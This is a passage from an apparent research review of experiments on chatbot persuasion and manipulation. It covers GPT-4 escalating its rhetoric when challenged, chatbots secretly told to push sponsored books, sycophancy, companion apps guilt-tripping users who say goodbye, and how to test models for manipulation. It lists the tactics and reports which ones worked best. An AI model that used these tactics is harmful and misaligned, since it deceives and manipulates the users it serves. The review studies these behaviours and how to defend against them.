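Sasaki and Inaba also found that people's acceptance jumped in the same exchange where Yuu gave in. However, participants rated their acceptance afterwards, with the whole conversation in front of them. They had first practised judging whether Yuu had accepted an argument, and may have guessed from this what the researchers were looking for. Part of the jump was also a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had held acceptance down.

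### When users push back

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4's advice on which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers studied 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output, and logged 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which would fit if the 72 were the ones who challenged the model.

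When a consultant first challenged it, GPT-4 tended to repeat its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with them.

Repeating a conclusion when challenged isn't necessarily manipulation, because the conclusion may be right. Stephen Downes, commenting on the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer and notes that the model dates from 2023. The study's categories are also broad. They include appeals to logic, which almost any reply to a sceptical question will contain, and apologies for errors, which are normally good.

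The logs are evidence of how that model behaved, but they can't show that the escalation changed anyone's mind, because no consultant was randomly assigned to a calmer version. In the jagged-frontier experiment, which several of the same researchers ran, consultants who used GPT-4 got a business problem wrong more often, but the experiment didn't test whether rhetoric was the reason. A fair test would have the model respond to the same challenge with either a neutral review of the evidence or an emotional defence, and compare how many people kept a wrong answer after each.

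### Whether facts beat tricks

In the experiments on 707 issues, models told to use evidence were more persuasive than models told to use storytelling or moral reframing. This supports only a narrow version of the claim that facts persuade better than tricks. Storytelling and moral reframing can be honest, so the result is little evidence about how facts compare with false urgency or staged commitments. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that storytelling and moral reframing may work better when humans use them, for example because people find an AI less empathic.

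It is less clear that the facts persuaded people through their content. Under the elaboration likelihood model, someone without the time or interest to examine each claim may take a long list of them as a sign of expertise. With 22.5 claims in a conversation of average length, a new one would arrive every 24 seconds. Hardly anyone could check them at that rate, so the density of claims would itself act as a cue to expertise.

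Invented endorsements persuaded people much less than invented statistics did, which counts against the idea that an air of expertise is enough to persuade. People seem to respond to information that bears on the question, whether or not it is true. Someone who changes their mind because of an invented statistic may be reasoning sensibly from a false premise. Giving them that statistic is still manipulation under a definition that includes misrepresenting information, but false evidence misled them rather than a bias.

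An experiment could test whether chatbots change beliefs through biases or through arguments. A chatbot would give one group five relevant claims, a second group the same five plus 15 true but irrelevant ones, and a third group 20 relevant claims, all in the same tone and at the same length. If the irrelevant claims persuaded people as much as the additional relevant ones, people would be responding to the number of claims. If the irrelevant claims added nothing, people would be weighing the content.

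So far, there is good evidence that dense, factual-sounding replies make a chatbot more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed on how much of that effect comes from reasoning. Anyone judging a transcript should therefore check its claims as well as look for flattery or pressure, because a conversation without such tricks can still mislead. If 30% of the claims are false, as in the most persuasive conversations, checking just five at random will turn up at least one falsehood about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

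## How chatbots steer choices

Chatbots can also influence what people do, such as which product they buy or how long they keep talking. Companies have a financial reason to try this. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, reports that Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had put advertisements into AI products by January 2026, and that OpenAI had announced it would test them in ChatGPT. An advertisement beside an answer is less worrying than an answer written to sell something, and most of the experiments on products test answers written to sell.

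### The sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest told a chatbot what they wanted to read. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

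Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got the five closest matches, and the software picked one of them at random to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better suited to the reader, on average, than the others. Without any promotion, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The experiments had five conditions:

- Search: sponsored books came first on each page of results.
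- Chat placement: the chatbot showed the sponsored book first, with the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own description of every book, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored one and never reveal this.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same aim, but participants got a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
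- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot's instructions also required it to be subtle and avoid suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in that rate after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
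| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points compared with chat placement. The five models did not differ significantly. If the baseline rate were 30%, the same odds ratio would raise it to about 65%, or 45% for the concealed version.

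Those effects are very large, but this kind of choice is easy to shift. All five books roughly matched the reader's request, so the reader lost nothing by choosing the sponsored one.

Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion condition reported that the chatbot was biased, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Even in the labelled condition, where everyone had received a warning, only 39.9% reported bias. Some people evidently knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books but didn't call that bias, so the question may understate awareness in the other groups too.

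The cash offer tested whether people valued their chosen book. They kept it at similar rates in every condition, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. The test is weak because few people can have cared much which book they got. Roughly two thirds of every group preferred a dollar to their book, even though the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. The result still suggests that steered readers were no less happy with their choice than the others.

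The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points, measured across all participants, most of whom had already taken the money. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book gave it up, while five people switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to reactance. It could also be a sensible correction, since a recommendation is worth less to someone who learns that the software picked the book at random.

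### Faint praise for the alternatives

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three AI models check every book description for 11 tactics. In the persuasion condition, the chatbot was 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books than for the others. It was also more likely to link sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and to mention their popularity (33 points). It was more likely to include caveats and warnings for the other books (55 points) and to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way (42 points).

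How the chatbot described the alternatives best predicted whether the reader chose the sponsored book. Conversations in which it hedged about every alternative but never about the sponsored book were 21 points more likely to end in that choice than conversations that treated all the books alike. The equivalent difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise for the sponsored book had no clear relationship with whether the reader chose it.

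Praise may still persuade people. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so there were hardly any without praise for comparison.

The figures for hedging are also associations, because Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's instructions but not its tactics. Suppose a reader asks for a novel about space travel, and the search returns one good match, which happens to be sponsored, and four fantasy novels. An honest chatbot would warn the reader about the fantasy novels, but the reader would have picked the space novel anyway, so hedging would predict success without causing it.

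The concealed condition offers a partial check. Chatbots in this condition were told to write descriptions of similar length. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and sponsored choices fell by about 20 points, as we would expect if neglecting the alternatives matters. But the chatbots were also told to be subtle in general, and they made fewer appeals to the reader's tastes. A cleaner experiment would use the same words to praise one book every time and randomly vary whether the other books came with caveats.

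### Labels and disclosure

The rate of sponsored choices was 61.2% without the warning and "Sponsored" label, and 55.5% with both. Chance could explain the difference, as the plausible range for the effect runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a fully randomised one, because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled group.

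A fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on policy opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, a second saw a card and a banner labelling the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

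Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew that they were talking to an AI. This matters for regulation because, since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but not to tell them what the AI is trying to achieve.

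If the "Sponsored" label had also halved the chatbot's influence, it would have cut the rate of sponsored choices by about 17 points, which is outside the plausible range. This may be because a label shows which book a company is promoting, while the card showed how the chatbot would try to persuade people. Or perhaps people don't mind sponsorship, because a sponsored book can still be good. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

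It is also unclear which part of the card mattered. All three groups had read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already had reason to expect persuasion. The instruction to hide the aim may have put people off, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. A campaign could also lie on the card, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

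The evidence does not show that labelling a chatbot as AI protects people against persuasion. Disclosing its instructions looks more promising, but the card that disclosed them may also have led people to discount accurate information, because this chatbot had been instructed to persuade with facts and evidence.

### Summaries that leave out the complaints

A chatbot can influence a choice even when nobody has told it to sell anything. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI-written summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The university calls this "32% more likely", but it is a gain of 32 percentage points. The same odds ratio would raise a 30% baseline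 to about 67%.

That figure can't be applied to AI summaries in general, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. Across all the summaries they checked, the tone changed in 26.5% of cases. Even if all those changes were as extreme and favourable as the chosen examples, and the other summaries had no effect, the average gain would be only about 8 points. The models were also small or old by today's standards, and participants only said what they would buy.

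In a related experiment, shoppers who took advice from a conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about markets and competition.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

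The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with the critical one, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

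People trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In another of the experiments, agreement had much the same effect on people's judgement whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a normal chatbot or an especially sycophantic one.

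The normal chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, narrowing the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version moderated people's views less, but it still did not push them significantly further towards their first leaning compared with no chat. People also found it less useful and enjoyable than the normal version.

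The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their original view than a less agreeable one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found something similar in problem-solving tasks, where a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of its users' mistaken beliefs. But even a flattering chatbot can mention a point the user had missed, which probably matters more when someone is choosing an investment than when they want to hear that they were right about a quarrel. People may also stop enjoying agreement when there is too much of it.

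Flattery, unlike slanted book descriptions, is easy to spot when people look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to judge chatbots rated the highly sycophantic ones as far more sycophantic than the others (d = 2.32).

The evidence that sycophantic chatbots distort people's judgement is mixed. None of these experiments tested flattery followed by a request.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

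Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with the companion before signing off. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of conversations overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

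The audit can't show that the companies intended this. Users create the characters on some of the apps, and a model playing a jealous lover may produce such lines even if no one designed them to keep people online.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes:

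| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.93 |

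All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" worked, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. Many people replied only out of politeness. In the conversations the researchers read, about three quarters of those who replied repeated that they were leaving.

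The most effective line had an advantage because it promised one more thing, and people had to reply to hear it. The experiment also told people when to say goodbye, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same line worked about equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. We can't tell from either experiment how guilt affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

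De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving these replies. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the arm-grabbing reply. It averaged 43 after the curiosity line, no higher than after the neutral farewell, so the tactic that kept people chatting longest was also one of the least likely to drive them away.

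There is good evidence that such replies delay people by a minute or so, but it comes from only one team. It is not known whether they lead to heavier use over months.

### Which classic biases are at work

Cialdini's principles explain little of this. None of the experiments tested reciprocity, staged commitments or scarcity. The "one more thing" line works by withholding information to make people curious, and curiosity isn't one of Cialdini's principles. De Freitas and colleagues classify the line as fear of missing out, but it doesn't rely on scarcity because nothing is running out.

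The book-selling chatbots used social proof, but conversations that relied on it more were no more likely to succeed. The plausible range runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better, so it includes gains as small as those in online shops. Authority may be part of why flattery works, since agreement had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. But Cheng and colleagues didn't randomly vary how objective the adviser seemed, and nobody varied how much readers trusted the book-selling chatbot.

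Framing seems the closest match, but the AI summaries and the slanted book descriptions changed both the wording and which facts people saw. Someone who buys a headset because the summary left out complaints about the battery may be reasoning sensibly from incomplete information.

The chatbot in the book experiment was probably persuasive because it described both the products it was promoting and the competing ones. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Real shoppers can read other reviews, and nobody has yet tested how much of the 34-point gain would remain if they did.

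## How to test a conversational system for manipulation

A transcript can show that a chatbot used false urgency or appealed to guilt, but not whether this changed anybody's mind. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, they therefore measured both propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how much people change after talking to it.

The test consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind tested its own company's model, so replication by outside researchers would be valuable, and the paper includes most of the materials they would need.

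### Setting and instructions

It is best to test a system in the setting where people will use it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in 13,590 scenarios, without human participants, across six settings that ranged from bargaining to sorting an inbox. The models had no stable tendency to manipulate, so testers can learn little about how a model will behave in a sale from how it behaves in a debate. A shop can test its chatbot on shopping, but a general-purpose model needs to be tested in several settings.

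The tester also has to choose between real and invented topics. Akbulut and colleagues used real policy questions, such as police use of facial recognition, but invented the investment funds and food supplements. Participants can't lose their savings on invented products and have no prior opinion of them. But people probably change their minds more easily about a fund they have just heard of than about a policy they have argued over for years.

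The next step is to tell the system what to achieve. In both of DeepMind's versions, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning someone against a policy. In the "explicit steering" version, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they named no cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people. The first version tests what somebody with bad intentions could get from the model, and the second is closer to how a business that just wants sales would use it. Testing everyday use requires a third version with no goal, because even the milder instruction asks the model to persuade.

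### Choosing a control

The result of a test depends heavily on what the control group does:

| Control group | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no information | The whole effect of the conversation | Any relevant facts might have had the same effect |
| Reads one-sided arguments | What a conversation adds to reading | Depends on how persuasive the text is |
| Talks to a neutral chatbot | What slanted or manipulative replies add | Neutral replies may be shorter or duller |
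| Talks to a human adviser | Whether an AI has more influence than a person | People are hard to recruit and pair |

DeepMind gave its control group six cards to turn over, all favouring one side as the chatbot did. When the choice involved an investment fund, three cards praised the fund and three criticised the alternative. This is a demanding comparison, but it can't show how many people would have changed their minds without any persuasion.

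*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, used neutral replies with similar content. This is the better choice for isolating manipulation, provided the neutral replies contain the same facts.

Using human advisers in a test creates practical problems. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) moved people to the AI group if no human partner turned up within three minutes. They made up 66 of the 141 people in that group. Assignment was therefore not fully random, and the people who were moved may have differed from the others, for example by logging on at a quieter time.

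### Measuring beliefs and actions

Asking people for their opinions before and after the conversation shows whose opinions changed and in which direction, but a control group is still needed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) offered participants topics that those participants had rated low on belief and confidence. Some of those ratings would probably have risen when participants were asked again, whatever the chatbot wrote.

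Akbulut and colleagues converted ratings on a 0-to-100 scale into yes/no outcomes. To count as a yes, people who started on the opposing side had to cross the midpoint. People who were neutral or already agreed had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Such cut-offs make the results easy to read, but a move from 49 to 51 counts while one from 10 to 45 does not. It is better to report the average change as well.

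A costly action then tests whether people will act on their new opinion. Participants could first do something free, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could then give up part of a bonus for a campaign group or a supplement trial, or invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen. The campaign groups were fictitious, and participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window to check.

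The investment was hardly a sacrifice. A $1 stake could become $2, stay at $1 or shrink to $0.50, so if the three outcomes were equally likely, it would return $1.17 on average. About half of the people who had only read the cards took it. These are the main results, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, hidden goal only | Chatbot, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
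| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy issues, the chatbots changed opinions, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. Petition signing rose from 34% with the cards to 39% and 40% with the chatbots. People only saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so this increase may just mean that more of them ended up agreeing with the chatbot.

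The health results show how a persuasive control can mislead. The chatbot told to use cues strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% in health but only 17% in finance, so compared with them the chatbot looks useless in health (an odds ratio of 1.04) and powerful in finance (4.76).

The health cards were invented reviews from a focus group, which may have been more vivid than the analysts' views on the finance cards. The health chatbot may also have performed worse, since people rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive. A control group given no information would have helped to separate these explanations.

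### Counting manipulative cues

After consulting outside experts, the researchers counted eight cues:

- Appeal to fear: exaggerating a danger or inventing one.
- Appeal to guilt: making people feel that they have done wrong, or will do wrong by not acting.
- Othering and maligning: attributing bad qualities to an out-group or blaming it unfairly.
- Doubt in the environment: undermining trust in the people and institutions around the user.
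- Doubt in perception: making users distrust their own memory or judgement.
- False promises: offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- Social conformity pressure: pressing people to follow a group's norms.
- False urgency or scarcity: rushing people with a supposed limit on time or supply.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has a longer list of tactics, which includes flattery and appeals to hope. A longer list misses less manipulation, but it could also lead a tester to flag honest encouragement, which also involves praise and hope.

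In the policy conversations, at least one of the eight cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common.

The AI judge that did the counting was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a harder set full of borderline cases. Experts who labelled a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance. Two of Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately on how to label 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The team instead had their chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and used that choice as the label. This method works only when the tester controls the chatbot, and it assumes that each reply follows the plan.

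Errors by the judge matter most when cues are rare. Suppose that a judge detects 90% of real cues but also flags 5% of clean replies. If it reports a rate of 8.8%, the true rate t satisfies

0.9t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.088

which gives t = 4.5%. A reported rate of 30.3% would mean a true rate of 29.8%. False alarms would therefore double the lower figure and barely change the higher one.

DeepMind's judge may have done better than this. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 1.9%. But one-sided arguments contain more borderline cases, such as a warning that may or may not exaggerate a real risk. The best check is to have trained people label a random sample of replies from each group.

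### More cues, but not always more influence

The model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but this often made no clear difference to what people believed or did. Of the 12 comparisons between the two chatbots, covering four outcomes in three domains, only three were significant: both belief measures in health, and strengthened beliefs in finance. Sabour and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from giving a list of tactics to a chatbot that already had a hidden goal.

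The cues may still have an effect. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 49% of people changed sides with the chatbot told to use cues and 46% with the other chatbot. The instruction could plausibly have lowered the share who changed sides by as much as 3 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9. The other chatbot also used some cues. If 8.8% of its replies contained one, and cues occurred independently from one reply to the next, 37% of its five-reply conversations would include at least one, compared with 84% for the chatbot told to use them.

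Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group or raised doubts about the user's environment. These are correlations, so they don't show that appealing to fear makes people change less. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The researchers also had to revise these correlations after finding a data error, and they didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests. If no cue had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

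1 − 0.95³² = 81%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.16%. The researchers corrected their main comparisons with a less strict method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to action more often. However, these comparisons included people who had only read the cards, and the policies differed between countries, so the results don't show that the chatbot had more influence in one country than another. To test that, researchers would compare the difference between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

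### How many people to recruit

To compare two rates, p₀ and p₁, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 30% to 36%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2304) / 0.0036 ≈ 960

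so a test with three groups, like DeepMind's, needs nearly 2,900 people. To detect a rise of 3 points it would need about 3,750 per group, but for a rise of 15 points 160 would be enough.

DeepMind's study had between 1,000 and 1,220 people per group in each domain, enough to detect a change of 6 percentage points in the share of people who took an action. But only about 500 per group started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards. With 500 per group, a study can reliably detect a change from 30% only if it is at least about 8 points. Dividing those people among three countries leaves fewer than 200 per group, so an analysis of one country could easily miss a useful effect.

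### Simulated users

Because recruiting thousands of people is expensive, many testers have a second model play the user. In DeepMind's simulated conversations, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the instructions asked for them and 22.3% when they didn't, both more than twice the rates with people. The simulation correctly showed which instructions produced more cues but overestimated how often real users would see them.

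Simulations are even less reliable for measuring efficacy. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 British people read online comments about three topics, including a universal basic income. Six models then each simulated every participant. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and they gave too many neutral answers. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. When given a person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant lean in either direction, but none could generate realistic starting opinions.

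*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that the choice of simulated user can change which chatbot looks most persuasive.

Simulations do better on some classic biases. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) found that models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced the preference for existing arrangements that 1,100 people had shown in chatbot conversations. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a second study with 1,648 people, found that models had mixed success at predicting individual choices. The GPT-4 models did better than GPT-5, so a newer model is not always a better stand-in for people. The problems were also textbook ones, which may have been in the models' training data.

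Simulated users can help find bad replies and improve the instructions before people take part. A claim about how many people a chatbot would sway must be based on tests with people.

### Debriefing and follow-up

Researchers who mislead people in a test have to tell them so afterwards. DeepMind did this with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. Smith and colleagues first revealed the chatbot's hidden goal and asked people to judge its advice again, which also measured how much the advice depended on concealment. They then gave a full explanation.

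A quiz shows that people understood the debriefing, but they may still reason from a claim they now know to be false. Asking the original belief question again would show whether the chatbot still influences them.

Debriefing participants right away makes it hard to measure lasting influence, because the researchers have just tried to undo the effect. DeepMind's figures come from single conversations, and persuasion often fades, so they can't be taken as evidence of lasting change. One solution is to study persistence separately, using accurate arguments on low-stakes subjects, where delaying the debriefing would do little harm.

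Before-and-after ratings also don't show why people resist. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of the earlier dialogues with conspiracy believers. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues recommend reading transcripts, publishing the chatbot's instructions, and asking people beforehand how they think the system works.

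### Testing protection

The same methods can test whether a safeguard protects people from manipulation. In that case, everyone talks to the manipulative chatbot, but only some people get the safeguard.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a training exercise called LLMimic. For about 15 minutes, one group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and picked the answer that would earn the higher reward, while short notes explained why a model's output can be wrong or persuasive. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted certain hotels.

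| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for people's background, the odds ratio was 0.58, which would lower a 30% baseline to about 20% (plausibly 13% to 29%). But the evidence is weak. The result only just reached significance (p = .045), and the unadjusted 11-point difference narrowly missed it. None of the three differences was significant by itself. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, and nobody tested them again later.

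The results for the money request are another reason to be cautious about simulated users. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% when one AI tried to get money from another. The rate was 32.4% among the people who had watched the video, but that group had only 34 people.

Smith and colleagues tested whether warnings during a conversation can protect people from manipulation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. About half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and people could click to see the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. On average, the beliefs of people who had this help moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who didn't.

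This effect is much larger than LLMimic's, but the labels came from the chatbot's own plans, which an outside tool wouldn't have. After such an explicit warning, some people may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Neither experiment shows that people learned to tell good advice from bad. Donations to charity also fell after LLMimic, although chance could explain the drop. Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot for comparison. A better trial would give some people in each group an honest adviser and count how often they rejected good advice.
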